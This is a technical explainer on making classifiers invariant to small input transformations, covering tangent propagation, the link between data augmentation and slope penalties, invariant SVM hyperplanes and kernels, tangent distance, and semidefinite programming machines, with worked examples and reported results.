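The slope of a differentiable function is linear in the direction. If f has slope s₁ along t₁ and s₂ along t₂, its slope along p·t₁ + q·t₂ is p·s₁ + q·s₂. If both slopes are zero, the slope along every combination is also zero, and if they are small, its magnitude is at most |p|·|s₁| + |q|·|s₂|.

This is useful largely because combining small transformations corresponds to combining their tangent vectors, a result from the theory of Lie groups, which are families of transformations that vary smoothly with their parameters. Rotating a digit by a small angle and then shifting it slightly moves the image by the sum of the two separate movements, up to an error much smaller than either. For example, shifting a digit by one pixel and then rotating it by 0.1 radians puts it about a tenth of a pixel away from where it would land in the opposite order. If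 the shift and rotation are each ten times smaller, this discrepancy is a hundred times smaller.

Six tangent vectors cover all small linear changes of an image's coordinates: two shifts, a rotation, a scaling, and two deformations that stretch the image in one direction while squeezing it in another. Slant needs no separate vector because its tangent vector is half the rotation vector plus half the diagonal-stretch vector. A grid of virtual examples needs many more images, but it can cover the full range of each transformation, whereas the tangent vectors describe only the immediate neighbourhood of each digit.

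### The experiments of 1991

Simard and colleagues first tested the method on 480 small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. They trained on 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 images, tested on the remaining 160, and penalised the slope along horizontal and vertical shifts. The network had 5,194 connections but only 1,060 free parameters, because units at different positions shared their weights. They plotted test error against training-set size for tangent propagation and plain backpropagation, and they offer the comparison as evidence for their method, but they give no table of error rates. With 160 test images, each mistake adds 0.6 percentage points to the error, so small gaps between the curves could easily be due to chance. Weight sharing already gives a network some tolerance to shifts, so this is a fairly demanding test of a penalty on shifts. They ran further experiments with all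 six tangent vectors but published no figures for them.

The second experiment measured speed. A network with one input, 20 hidden units and one output had to learn a function of one variable that is flat around three points. The comparison method used nine generated training points, which covered the three plateaus. Tangent propagation used one point on each plateau and required a slope of zero there. Both methods were tuned for roughly the best performance, and their error was measured on the nine points.

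| Method | Forward passes per sweep | Sweeps until stable | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted copies | 9 | 8,000 | 72,000 |
| Tangent propagation | 6 | 1,300 | 7,800 |

The totals differ by a factor of 9.2, which Simard and colleagues round to about 10. They attribute the gap to the strength of the penalty, since tangent propagation can use a very large μ. With copies, the designer can strengthen the invariance only by making the distortions larger, and distortions that leave the plateau teach the network something false.

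Simard and colleagues designed this experiment to show the advantage, and a function with three plateaus is much simpler than a digit classifier. In 1998 they acknowledged that "not many experiments have been done with tangent propagation". They added that a network without spare capacity will not benefit, because the invariance is a strong constraint, and that training takes longer with the penalty. They expected little gain when the training set is already very large.

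### How copies turn into a tangent penalty

Two papers proved that virtual examples and tangent penalties lead to almost the same classifier when the transformations are small. *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning* (Leen, 1995) treats general transformations such as rotations, and *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) treats random noise added to the input.

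The derivation needs only a short expansion. Take one example x with target y and the squared error (f(x) − y)². Let e = f(x) − y be the error on the original, and let each copy have a random parameter θ, such as an angle, with mean zero and variance σ². As θ varies, the score moves along a curve, which for small θ is

f(x(θ)) ≈ f(x) + sθ + ½cθ².

Here s is the slope of the score along the trajectory at θ = 0, and c is its curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Subtracting y and squaring gives

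(e + sθ + ½cθ²)² = e² + 2esθ + (s² + ec)θ² + terms in θ³ and θ⁴.

Now average over the copies. The term 2esθ disappears because θ has mean zero, and θ² becomes σ². The average loss is therefore approximately

e² + σ²(s² + ec).

The first part is the loss on the original, and σ²s² is a tangent penalty with μ = σ². If the designer varies several parameters independently, each one adds its own slope penalty, weighted by its own variance. (Bishop's published formula has an extra factor of one half on the curvature term, which the expansion doesn't produce. His conclusion doesn't depend on it.)

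The remaining term, σ²·e·c, can be negative, so minimising it directly could drive it down without limit by making the curvature large. Leen and Bishop both show that it can be dropped if the network is flexible enough. With squared error, the best output for an input is the average of the correct targets for that input. Suppose 70% of people read an ambiguous digit as a 4 and 30% as a 9, and the target is 1 for a 4 and 0 for a 9. The best output is 0.7. The error is −0.3 for the first group and 0.7 for the second, which averages to zero, so the curvature term averages to zero too. Bishop stresses that the individual errors can be large as long as their average for each input is zero. Training on copies moves the best output slightly, by an amount proportional to σ², so the term that remains is proportional to σ⁴ and negligible when σ is small.

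The point that rotates by up to 20 degrees shows both the agreement and the gap. Suppose the angle is uniformly distributed over that range, so σ² = 0.041, and the target is 1.

| Classifier | Loss on x alone | With tangent penalty σ²s² | With σ²(s² + ec) | True average over copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = (1, −1) | 0 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.357 |
| w = (0.4, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| w = (2, 1) | 16 | 16 | 15.19 | 15.21 |

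The first two classifiers give x a score of exactly 1, so e is zero and the tangent penalty alone predicts the average well. The third gives x a score of 5, which squared error counts as an error of 4. Rotating the point lowers the score to 4.70, which reduces the loss. The tangent penalty does not account for this reduction because it has no curvature term. The classifier is linear, so the curvature here comes entirely from the bend in the trajectory.

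Splitting the average differently avoids the awkward term. For squared error, the average loss over the copies is exactly the squared error of the average score plus the variance of the score, for transformations of any size. For small transformations, the variance is about σ²s², which is the tangent penalty. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) extends this to other losses, where the variance is multiplied by half the curvature of the loss. *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* (2022) derives the penalty of Simard and colleagues from the same kind of expansion.

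The choice of loss therefore determines which examples the penalty affects most. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for a network whose output p is a probability, Bishop showed that the squared slope of the score, before it is converted to a probability, has a weight proportional to p(1 − p). An undecided example with p = 0.5 gets about 25 times the weight of a confident one with p = 0.99. The hinge loss is an extreme case because it consists of two straight pieces and has curvature only at the corner. This is related to why copies far from the decision boundary have no effect in an SVM.

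### Where the two methods part

The expansion holds only for small θ, and Leen warns against raising the variance to get a stronger penalty. For w = (1, −1), spreading the angles up to 60 degrees in either direction gives a predicted loss of 3.29 and a true average of 2.69. At 90 degrees, the predicted loss is 7.40 and the true average is 4.73. Small angles, however, limit the strength of the penalty. Angles that never exceed 20 degrees have a variance of at most 0.12, so no choice of copies in that range can reproduce a tangent penalty with μ = 1. Simard and colleagues ran into this limitation with the three plateaus.

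A tangent penalty has the opposite weakness, because a tangent vector doesn't determine how far the invariance should reach. If the score is flat at the original digit but drops steeply after 10 degrees of rotation, the penalty is zero, even though a copy rotated by 15 degrees would reveal the mistake.

That failure is especially likely in networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, a) and is standard in many later networks. Along a straight line, the score of a ReLU network consists of connected straight segments. Suppose the score stays at 1 until the digit has rotated by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, and then falls by 10 per radian. The slope and curvature at the original are both zero, so the penalty is zero, yet at 20 degrees the score is about −1.5. The h″ term in the training algorithm is also zero, so training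 can't reduce a slope by gradually moving a unit toward a flatter part of its activation function. *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation* (2019) addresses the same problem by extending a curvature measure for smooth networks to piecewise-linear ones.

Mirroring and other discrete symmetries have no tangent vector, but the designer can penalise the change in output, (f(t(x)) − f(x))², where t(x) is the mirrored image. Leen shows that training on transformed copies also adds this penalty. For transformations of any size, the average loss on the copies is the original loss plus the average squared change plus a correlation term, which is twice the error f(x) − y times the average change. The correlation term vanishes if the invariance holds or the network already gives the best possible output. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) uses a difference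 of this kind for networks without activation functions. If repeating one transformation, such as a quarter turn, generates the whole set, the network is invariant to the set exactly when its output doesn't change under that one transformation.

Leen also limits his result to the classifier with the lowest loss. He didn't compare how training reaches it, and he notes that adding transformed copies can make optimization easier or harder. Two methods with the same optimum may still produce different classifiers if training stops early.

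### Learning the tangent vectors from data

Tangent propagation requires the designer to specify the transformations. In *The Manifold Tangent Classifier* (2011), Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues instead used directions that a network had learned from unlabelled images. They assumed that real images lie close to a low-dimensional curved surface in the input space, and that different classes lie on separate surfaces. Moving a short way along the surface should then leave the label unchanged.

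To find the surface, Rifai and colleagues trained a contractive auto-encoder. An auto-encoder is a network that encodes its input as a list of features and then reconstructs the input from them. The contractive version also penalises the slope of the features in every input direction, which makes them less sensitive to changes in the input. But reconstruction requires the features to differ between neighbouring training images, so they stay sensitive only in the few directions in which those images vary. Rifai and colleagues found these directions for each image with a singular value decomposition of the encoder's Jacobian, which ranks input directions by how strongly the features respond to them. They kept the leading directions as tangent vectors, added an output layer, and trained the whole network on labelled images with the penalty of Simard and colleagues.

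On MNIST, most of the learned directions looked like small shifts and rotations, although nobody had specified these transformations. On news articles, the directions corresponded to adding or removing related words. Known invariances of text are usually discrete, but an article represented by its word counts can change by small amounts, so it can also have tangent vectors.

| Labelled MNIST digits | Convolutional network | Pretrained network, no tangent penalty | Same network with tangent penalty |
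|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.98% | 13.47% | 12.03% |
| 600 | 7.68% | 6.30% | 5.13% |
| 1,000 | 6.45% | 4.77% | 3.64% |
| 3,000 | 3.35% | 3.22% | 2.57% |
| Full training set | 0.95% | 1.04% | 0.81% |

The last two columns isolate the effect of the penalty, because both networks had the same pretraining. The penalty reduced the test error in every row, by between a tenth and a quarter. With the full training set, the networks had two hidden layers instead of one and used 15 tangent vectors per image. There the penalty led to 23 fewer errors on the 10,000 test images, so chance may account for part of the gain. The comparison with the convolutional network is less even when labels are scarce, since only the pretrained networks had seen the other training images without their labels. The final error of 0.81% is about the same as the 0.8% that Burges and Schölkopf had reported for an SVM trained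 on shifted support vectors. The method also improved on the best earlier result for predicting forest types from maps, with an error of 3.13% against 3.46%, in a task whose invariances would be hard for a designer to list.

Learned directions carry a risk that specified ones don't. Rifai and colleagues observe that most of the learned tangents leave the class unchanged, which implies that some may change it. If an image of a 4 lies close to the 9s, one of the leading directions could close its top, and the penalty would then train the network to ignore the difference between a 4 and a 9.

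### Slope penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly uses the link between training on transformed copies and penalising the slope to explain or design data augmentation, and less often adds the penalty directly. For example, *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) describes training a speech decoder on brain signals recorded outside the skull, with physiological artifacts added. To leading order, this is equivalent to training on clean signals with a penalty on the decoder's slope, and the penalty is strongest in the directions where the artifacts vary most. The approximation improves as the decoder converges, consistent with the condition on the errors that Leen and Bishop found.

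*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) targets shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right label in the training data but not elsewhere. Its training procedure adds noise to the shortcut features of an internal representation, which amounts to penalising the classifier's slope and curvature along them. The curvature penalty would be zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so the method uses GELU, a smooth activation function.

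Adding a slope penalty directly can make training unstable. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) reports adding one to an image generator, penalising the squared change in output after a small step in a chosen direction. Training diverged at every penalty weight the researchers tried above 0.0005. At 0.0005, the generator scored about 65 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 59 without the penalty. The researchers suspect that the penalty makes training noisier, and they preferred an objective that perturbs the input and keeps the ordinary training loss. The chosen direction wasn't a known invariance, so the result is weak evidence about rotations of digits, but it is a practical reason to use virtual examples.

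A designer can restrict the weights instead of penalising the slope. When a transformation acts linearly on the input, its tangent vector at x is Ax for a fixed matrix A, and a linear layer with weights w has slope w·(Ax) along the transformation. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) describes a weight projection, built from such matrices, that bounds how much the output can change under the transformation. Unlike a penalty at the training examples, this restriction applies at every input. The strength of the restriction has to be adjustable, because full invariance can leave nothing to learn. For rotations in the plane, w·(Ax) is zero at every x only if w is zero, whereas a tangent penalty at the single point (2, 1) still allows nonzero weights such as w = (2, 1).

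## Building the invariance into the SVM's objective or kernel

Tangent propagation adds a slope penalty to a neural network's loss, and training then needs a second, linearised network to compute the penalty's derivatives. The penalty is much easier to handle in a linear SVM. The slope of the SVM's score along a tangent vector t is w·t, so the penalty (w·t)² is quadratic in w, like the ‖w‖² that an SVM already minimises. In 1998 Schölkopf and colleagues showed that the ordinary SVM optimizer can therefore handle both terms at once after a change of input coordinates.

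### The invariant hyperplane

Let tᵢ be the tangent vector of the training example xᵢ. The method minimises

(1 − γ)‖w‖² + γ Σᵢ (w·tᵢ)²

subject to the usual margin constraints, yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1. With γ = 0 this is a plain SVM. As γ approaches 1, the boundary becomes as nearly parallel to the tangent vectors as the constraints allow. The penalty doesn't use the labels, so the sum can also include unlabelled inputs, and each example can have its own transformation.

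The change of coordinates takes three steps:

1. Let C² be the matrix (1 − γ)I + γ Σᵢ tᵢtᵢᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and tᵢtᵢᵀ contains the products of all pairs of entries of tᵢ. The objective is then wᵀC²w.
2. For γ below 1, all eigenvalues of C² are positive, so C² has an invertible square root C. Define v = Cw. The objective becomes ‖v‖², and the score w·x becomes v·(C⁻¹x).
3. The problem is now to minimise ‖v‖² subject to yᵢ(v·C⁻¹xᵢ + b) ≥ 1, which is a standard SVM trained on the inputs C⁻¹xᵢ.

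For the rotating point x = (2, 1), with t = (−1, 2) and γ = 0.9, C² is 0.1·I + 0.9·ttᵀ. This matrix multiplies t by 0.1 + 0.9·5 = 4.6 and the perpendicular vector (2, 1) by 0.1. So C⁻¹ multiplies the input's component along t by 1/√4.6 ≈ 0.47 and its component along (2, 1) by 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.16. A small rotation of x, which moves it along t, now moves it less than half as far as before.

We can see the effect on a boundary by adding the point (1, 2), with label −1 and no known transformation. A plain SVM trained on the two points gives w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the classifier that mislabels x once x has rotated by 18.4 degrees.

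| γ | w | b | Slope at x | Score of x at +20° | Distance from x to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 0 | −3 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | (3.45, 1.45) | −7.36 | −0.55 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Close to 1 | (4, 2) | −9 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The penalty fixes the error at 20 degrees, but the boundary ends up much closer to both points. Even with a slope of zero, the score falls from 1 to 0.40 over the arc, because the trajectory bends away from its tangent.

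A bigger limitation is that the same matrix C applies to every example. If we replace the second point with (−1, 2), its tangent vector is (−2, −1). The two matrices tᵢtᵢᵀ then add up to 5I, so C² is 4.6I and C⁻¹ shrinks the plane equally in all directions. The penalty no longer favours any boundary direction over another, since a straight line can't run parallel to trajectories that point in different directions.

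Schölkopf and colleagues explain that shifts change some combinations of pixels in an image much more than others, so C⁻¹ gives more weight to the relative proportions of ink than to the positions of lines. With the kernel (x·x′)⁴ and 5,000 MNIST training digits, a plain SVM misclassified 4.0% of the 10,000 test images. Multiplying the images by C⁻¹, computed from horizontal and vertical shifts, reduced this to 3.6% at the best of four settings, but the strongest penalty they tried raised it to 4.2%. Shifting the support vectors and retraining gave 2.8%. The advantages of the invariant hyperplane over that method were that classification was no slower than with an ordinary SVM and that additional transformations hardly affected training time.

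The gain may be modest because the derivation assumes a linear classifier. The kernel's boundary is a curved surface of degree 4, so w·t in the input space is not the slope of the score that the SVM computes.

### Moving the penalty into feature space

The penalty can instead be applied in the feature space, where the kernel classifier is linear. A small transformation of xᵢ moves its feature vector Φ(xᵢ) in some direction dΦ(xᵢ), and the matrix C² is then computed from these directions instead of the tᵢ. This matrix is often too large to compute directly. For example, the kernel (x·x′)³ on images of 256 pixels has about 2.8 million distinct features, so C² would have about 8 trillion entries. Chapelle and Schölkopf gave two ways to avoid this computation.

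The first uses inner products between the tangent vectors. If xᵢ′ is a slightly transformed copy of xᵢ, then dΦ(xᵢ)·dΦ(xⱼ) is approximately

k(xᵢ′, xⱼ′) − k(xᵢ′, xⱼ) − k(xᵢ, xⱼ′) + k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

which needs only four kernel values. For n tangent vectors, these numbers form an n-by-n matrix. Its eigenvalues λₚ and eigenvectors uₚ determine a new kernel,

k̃(x, x′) = k(x, x′)/(1 − γ) − Σₚ cₚ gₚ(x) gₚ(x′).

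Here gₚ(x) is the sum over i of the i-th entry of uₚ times the slope of k(xᵢ, x) as xᵢ moves along its tangent vector, and cₚ = (1/λₚ)·(1/(1 − γ) − 1/(γλₚ + 1 − γ)), which is positive. The sum over p therefore removes most of the similarity between two inputs along the tangent directions. In the rotation example, the new kernel is 10(x·x′) − 1.96(t·x)(t·x′), which equals the inner product of C⁻¹x and C⁻¹x′. A standard SVM trained with k̃ includes the slope penalty.

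This takes a lot of memory and computing time when there are several transformations. Seven transformations of the 7,291 USPS training digits would give 51,037 tangent vectors and a matrix of 2.6 billion entries, and the time needed to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the matrix's width.

The second way uses kernel principal component analysis, which finds the directions in feature space along which the training examples vary most. The n training examples span at most n dimensions, however many features there are, so n coordinates per example are enough to reproduce every inner product between them. The program converts each input to these coordinates and runs the linear method on them. The matrix C² is then n by n, regardless of the number of transformations. However, a tangent vector can point partly out of the space that the examples span, and the coordinates lose that part.

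### Experiments on a circle and on digits

Chapelle and Schölkopf first tried a problem well suited to the method. They drew 30 training points at random from a square around the origin and labelled each by whether it lay inside a circle centred at the origin. The known invariance was rotation, and the kernel was Gaussian, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²). They repeated the experiment 100 times.

| Method | Average test error |
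|---|---|
| Plain SVM | 6.25% |
| SVM with virtual examples | 3.87% |
| Slope penalty in feature space, γ close to 1 | 1.11% |

The error kept falling as γ approached 1. This is expected, because rotation by any angle leaves these labels unchanged, so a stronger penalty doesn't impose a false constraint. For digits, the invariance holds only for small transformations, so a designer has to tune γ; the strongest penalty gave 4.2% error on MNIST.

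The second test was to separate the USPS digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Chapelle and Schölkopf split the training set into 23 subsets of 317 digits, trained on each with a degree-3 polynomial kernel, and averaged the test errors. Their plots cover errors from about 5.4% to 6.8%, and they describe their method as much better than virtual examples. Horizontal shifts helped more than vertical ones, possibly because the USPS digits were already centred vertically. The exact kernel and the principal-component version differed much more here than on the circle. In the plane, 30 examples nearly span the part of feature space that matters, but 317 digits of 256 pixels each don't.

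The comparison was not entirely fair to the SVM with virtual examples, which trained on the originals and one shifted copy of each, moved up in one test and right in the other. A slope penalty treats opposite directions alike because it squares the slope. Adding copies shifted the other way would have been a fairer test and might have closed some of the gap.

The subsets were also small because the method doesn't scale easily. Chapelle and Schölkopf called for a large-scale version, and *Invariances in Kernel Methods* (Pozdnoukhov and Bengio, 2004) still described the method as not really suitable for large data sets. By then, the virtual support vector method could train on all of MNIST.

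### Do points far from the boundary matter?

Chapelle and Schölkopf suggest that their result on digits arises because virtual examples enforce an invariance only near the decision boundary, while the slope penalty enforces it at every training example. Neither a training example far outside the margin nor its transformed copy can become a support vector, so adding the copy does not change the classifier.

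Only the region near the boundary affects the labels, and Schölkopf and colleagues grant that a constant score isn't strictly necessary elsewhere. But they point out that it is hard to predict before training which examples will be support vectors. Chapelle and Schölkopf want to keep the implied probability of the label steady. That is a good reason if someone uses the scores, for instance to send doubtful digits to a human reader, but it doesn't explain a lower error rate.

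The objection is correct for any example that scores at least 1 along its whole permitted trajectory, because all its copies have zero hinge loss. But an example that starts far from the boundary can still cross it along its trajectory. This is why the virtual support vector method missed C in the earlier example, where A = (1, 0) and C = (3, 10) were labelled +1 and B = (−1, 0) was labelled −1. Applying the slope penalty to all three points gives the last two rows of this table.

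| Method | w (b = 0) | Score of C at +20° | Score of A at −20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual support vectors | (1.06, 0) | −0.64 | 1.00 |
| Copies of all three points | (1.12, 0.16) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slope penalty, γ = 0.01 | (1, 0.27) | 2.24 | 0.85 |
| Slope penalty, γ = 0.9 | (1, 2.70) | 27.5 | 0.02 |

Both versions of the penalty correct the error on C. With γ = 0.9, though, the boundary tilts so far that A is almost misclassified. C's tangent vector is about ten times as long as A's, and the penalty squares the slope, so C counts for about a hundred times as much, even though its score of 27.5 puts it in no danger of being misclassified. Points far from the boundary can matter, but the penalty doesn't distinguish those that do from those that don't.

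Points far from the boundary probably matter most when training data are scarce. With 30 points in a square, keeping the score flat along the rotation at every point shapes the boundary even where no training point lies nearby. With 60,000 digits, many examples lie near each part of the boundary, and their copies already constrain it. This would fit both the gains on 317 digits and the strong results of virtual support vectors on all of MNIST, but none of these experiments compared the two methods at both sizes.

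Walder and Lovell, in *Homogenised Virtual Support Vector Machines*, train on virtual examples and add a penalty on the variance of the score within each group, which consists of an example and its copies. Calculating this penalty exactly would take as much computation as the method of Chapelle and Schölkopf. But a support vector's margin violation is 1 − y·f(x), and all members of a group have the same label, so the difference between the scores of two support vectors in a group has the same size as the difference between their violations. Walder and Lovell therefore penalise the differences between violations, which the SVM computes anyway. Two copies with a positive label that score 0.2 and 0.9 give a penalty of (0.8 − 0.1)² = 0.49, and two that score 3 and 5 give none, because neither violates the margin.

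The method therefore returns to enforcing the invariance only near the boundary, but it needs only a small change to standard SVM software and, by their account, no more computation than the virtual support vector method. They tested it on a circle problem with 15 training points and one rotated copy of each, repeated 100 times. Test errors ranged from about 11% to 17%, and a stronger variance penalty reduced the error at every setting of the penalty on margin violations. They left tests on real data to future work.

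### Changing the distance between inputs

A Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs, so changing that distance can also build in an invariance. The best-known example is tangent distance, which Simard, Le Cun and Denker introduced in 1993 for nearest-neighbour classifiers. These classifiers give a new image the label of the most similar stored image. Ordinary distance compares the images pixel by pixel, so a thick, slanted 9 can be closer to a thick, slanted 4 than to a thin, upright 9.

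Ideally, the program would compare the two trajectories and use the shortest distance between them. That search is slow and can get stuck, because the trajectories curve. Tangent distance replaces each trajectory with its flat tangent approximation and finds

minimum over a and b of ‖(x + Σⱼ aⱼtⱼ) − (x′ + Σⱼ bⱼtⱼ′)‖,

where tⱼ and tⱼ′ are the tangent vectors of the two images. This is a linear least-squares problem, so the program solves a small system of linear equations. In a one-sided version only one of the two inputs moves. For x = (2, 1), the copy rotated by 20 degrees is 0.78 away in ordinary distance, and the point (2.6, 1.3) is closer, at 0.67. Letting x slide along its tangent reduces the first distance to 0.13 and leaves the second at 0.67, so the rotated copy is now the nearer one.

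The flat approximation also limits the invariance to small transformations. A 6 is close to a slightly rotated 6 but still far from a 9, because a straight line along the tangent soon leaves the circular path that rotation traces. Simard and colleagues used seven transformations and reported 2.5% error on USPS, against 5.7% for nearest neighbours with ordinary distance. Two members of the group labelled the test set by hand and also had 2.5% error. With 60,000 training digits from another set, tangent distance had 1.1% error and ordinary distance 2.4%, but a boosted convolutional network did better. Simard and colleagues suggest that a sophisticated learner can pick up some of the invariance from that much data.

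Comparing a new digit with thousands of stored ones is slow, especially with tangent distance, which takes far more computation than an ordinary distance. Simard and colleagues first filtered the candidates using quicker distances on shrunken images. They computed the full tangent distance for only about one digit in twenty, and then for only five candidates. This made classification roughly 500 times faster.

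Kernel jittering, which DeCoste and Burl proposed in 2000, uses actual transformations instead of tangents. To compare x with x′, the program transforms x′ in every allowed way, finds the copy x′_q closest to x in feature space, and uses k(x, x′_q) as the kernel value. *Distortion-Invariant Recognition via Jittered Queries* (Burl and DeCoste, 2000) applies the same idea to the image being classified. The program distorts the new image and searches for stored examples that match any of the distorted versions. Preliminary tests with shifts and shears gave 1.35% error on handwritten digits. Training takes less computation and classification takes more, which suits a designer who must train many models to choose between them. With nine shifts, each comparison takes nine kernel evaluations. Pozdnoukhov and Bengio name this as the method's main drawback and propose kernels that make the same comparison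 with formulas. For very high-dimensional inputs, however, they found that the invariance had almost no influence on one of their kernels.

### Kernels with adjustable invariance

Haasdonk and Burkhardt turned these ideas into two methods that start with an ordinary kernel k and any set T of transformations, including discrete sets.

The first recipe averages k(t(x), t′(x′)) over all pairs of transformations t and t′ in T. The averaged kernel equals the inner product of the average feature vector of the copies of x and that of the copies of x′. It is positive definite whenever k is, meaning it is an inner product in some feature space, as SVM theory requires. However, averaging can fail to add any invariance. The average of all copies of (2, 1) rotated by up to 20 degrees either way is 0.98 times (2, 1), so averaging the linear kernel x·x′ over these rotations gives 0.96·(x·x′), which is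 no more invariant than before. The recipe needs a nonlinear kernel, such as a Gaussian.

The second recipe takes a distance-based kernel and replaces the distance between x and x′ with the smallest distance between any transformed copy of x and any transformed copy of x′. A designer can add a penalty for large transformations, so that a match that needs a 20-degree rotation counts as less close than one that needs 2 degrees. The resulting kernel follows the transformation set more accurately but usually isn't positive definite. Some learning algorithms therefore can't use it, though Haasdonk and Burkhardt report that SVMs can.

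They compared both methods on 40 points in two concentric rings, with rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction, over 20 random training sets.

| Kernel | Test error | Share of examples that became support vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4.8% | 41% |
| Averaged over rotations | 0.1% | 19% |
| Smallest distance over rotations | 0% | 8.5% |

On USPS, the averaged kernel with shifts reduced the error of a Gaussian SVM from 4.5% to 3.2%, which only matches the published result for virtual support vectors with a polynomial kernel. The distance recipe also helped to recognise 20 classes of bacteria from light-scattering spectra, where the error fell from 4.20% to 2.91% when the kernel allowed for changes in the intensity and baseline of the spectrum.

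### Can a kernel be globally invariant?

Haasdonk and Burkhardt prove that one can build a globally invariant kernel from any invariant function, and the averaging recipe produces one whenever T is a complete group, such as all rotations. Chapelle and Schölkopf, however, cite a 1999 book chapter by Burges and write that no non-trivial kernel is globally invariant. They therefore use tangent vectors to aim for local invariance.

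The two claims conflict only if the first applies to every kernel and every transformation, and Chapelle and Schölkopf state it in one line without conditions. Read that broadly, it is false. The kernel k(x, x′) = ‖x‖²‖x′‖² is positive definite and isn't constant, and rotating either point about the origin leaves it unchanged. The description that Haasdonk and Burkhardt give of the same chapter is also more limited. For differentiable transformations, they explain, Burges expressed invariance as a set of partial differential equations whose solutions are the invariant kernels. For rotations in the plane the equation is

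x₁·∂k/∂x₂ − x₂·∂k/∂x₁ = 0,

and any function of the length of x solves it. Solving such equations is feasible for inputs with a few entries and, in their judgement, far from practical even for small images.

Part of the confusion is that "invariant" has two meanings. Haasdonk and Burkhardt distinguish simultaneous invariance, where the kernel's value stays the same if both inputs undergo the same transformation, from total invariance, where it stays the same even if only one input is transformed. The Gaussian kernel has simultaneous invariance to rotation, since rotating both inputs together preserves the distance between them. Recognising a tilted digit requires total invariance, because the new digit is tilted and the stored ones aren't.

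For total invariance, a broad impossibility claim does hold in at least two cases:

- The transformations can turn any input into any other, as unlimited shifts of a point in the plane can. The kernel must then have the same value for every pair of inputs, so it is constant.
- The kernel depends only on distance, and the transformations include all rotations. Take two points at distance r from the origin. Rotating one of them gives every distance from 0 to 2r, and the kernel must have the same value for all of these. Since r can be any size, the kernel is constant. The same argument rules out kernels that depend only on the inner product, such as polynomials.

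The second case covers the kernels that most SVMs use, so choosing a better width for a Gaussian can't give total invariance to rotation. In *Learning with Transformation Invariant Kernels*, Walder and Chapelle (2007) proved a related result, that no non-trivial positive definite kernel depends only on distance and is also invariant to scaling. Kernels that satisfy a weaker condition than positive definiteness can have both properties, and Walder and Chapelle give an SVM algorithm for them.

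Burges himself evidently thought that kernel methods could be made invariant. In a patent filed in 1997, *Eliminating invariances by preprocessing for kernel-based methods*, he describes a preprocessor that makes a kernel method invariant under a symmetry transformation. Such a preprocessor computes an invariant function of the input, so an ordinary kernel applied to its output is totally invariant to that transformation. Total invariance to image rotation would make 6s indistinguishable from 9s, so for digits a designer would instead use the kernels of Haasdonk and Burkhardt with a limited range of angles.

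## Requiring correct classification along a whole trajectory: semidefinite programming machines

A slope penalty keeps the score steady close to each training example, and virtual examples keep it high at a few chosen points of the trajectory. With either method, the classifier can still be wrong at another allowed angle. In 2003 Graepel and Herbrich proposed the semidefinite programming machine, a linear classifier required to be right, by a margin of 1, at every point of the trajectory.

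If example i has the label yᵢ and the trajectory xᵢ(θ), the machine minimises ½‖w‖² subject to

yᵢ(w·xᵢ(θ)) ≥ 1 for every example i and every θ.

Apart from the missing constant b, this is the SVM's training problem with infinitely many constraints per example instead of one. The extra constraints restrict w further. To classify the single point x = (2, 1) correctly, w must point less than 90 degrees from x, which leaves a range of 180 degrees. If x may rotate by up to 20 degrees either way, w must stay within 70 degrees of x, and the range shrinks to 140 degrees. Graepel and Herbrich made the same comparison for six images of digits and found that the six trajectories determined w more precisely than the six images did.

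Infinitely many constraints cannot be checked one by one, so Graepel and Herbrich approximate each trajectory by a polynomial in θ. They then use a theorem to replace all the constraints for one example with a single condition on a small matrix.

### From a curve to a small matrix

The second-order Taylor approximation of a trajectory is

x̃(θ) = x + θt + θ²q,

where t is the tangent vector and q is half the second derivative at θ = 0, which describes how the curve bends. The score along this curve is a quadratic polynomial in θ, and the margin constraint requires

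p(θ) = y(w·x) − 1 + y(w·t)θ + y(w·q)θ²

never to be negative. Now put the three coefficients into a symmetric matrix:

```
G = [ y(w·x) − 1     ½y(w·t) ]
    [ ½y(w·t)        y(w·q)  ]
```

The polynomial p is nowhere negative exactly when G has no negative eigenvalue. For a 2×2 matrix, this means both diagonal entries are at least 0 and their product is at least the square of the off-diagonal entry.

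The proof uses the fact that a symmetric matrix G has no negative eigenvalue exactly when g(u, v) = G₁₁u² + 2G₁₂uv + G₂₂v² is nonnegative for all u and v. Setting u = 1 and v = θ gives p(θ), so if G has no negative eigenvalue, the margin holds at every θ. Conversely, suppose p is nonnegative everywhere. If u ≠ 0, then g(u, v) = u²·p(v/u) ≥ 0. If u = 0, then g(u, v) = G₂₂v², and G₂₂ can't be negative because p would then drop below zero for large θ.

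Nesterov's *Structure of non-negative polynomials and optimization problems* (1997) gives an exact description of this kind for polynomials in one variable of any degree. A polynomial of degree 4 needs a 3×3 matrix, whose entries are the coefficients of the products of 1, θ and θ². The θ² coefficient can go in the middle entry, in the top-right and bottom-left corners, or partly in each. For example, 1 − 2θ² + θ⁴ equals (θ² − 1)², so it is never negative. Putting the −2 in the middle gives the matrix a negative eigenvalue, which putting −1 in each of the two corners avoids. The optimizer finds a suitable split using one extra variable per training example.

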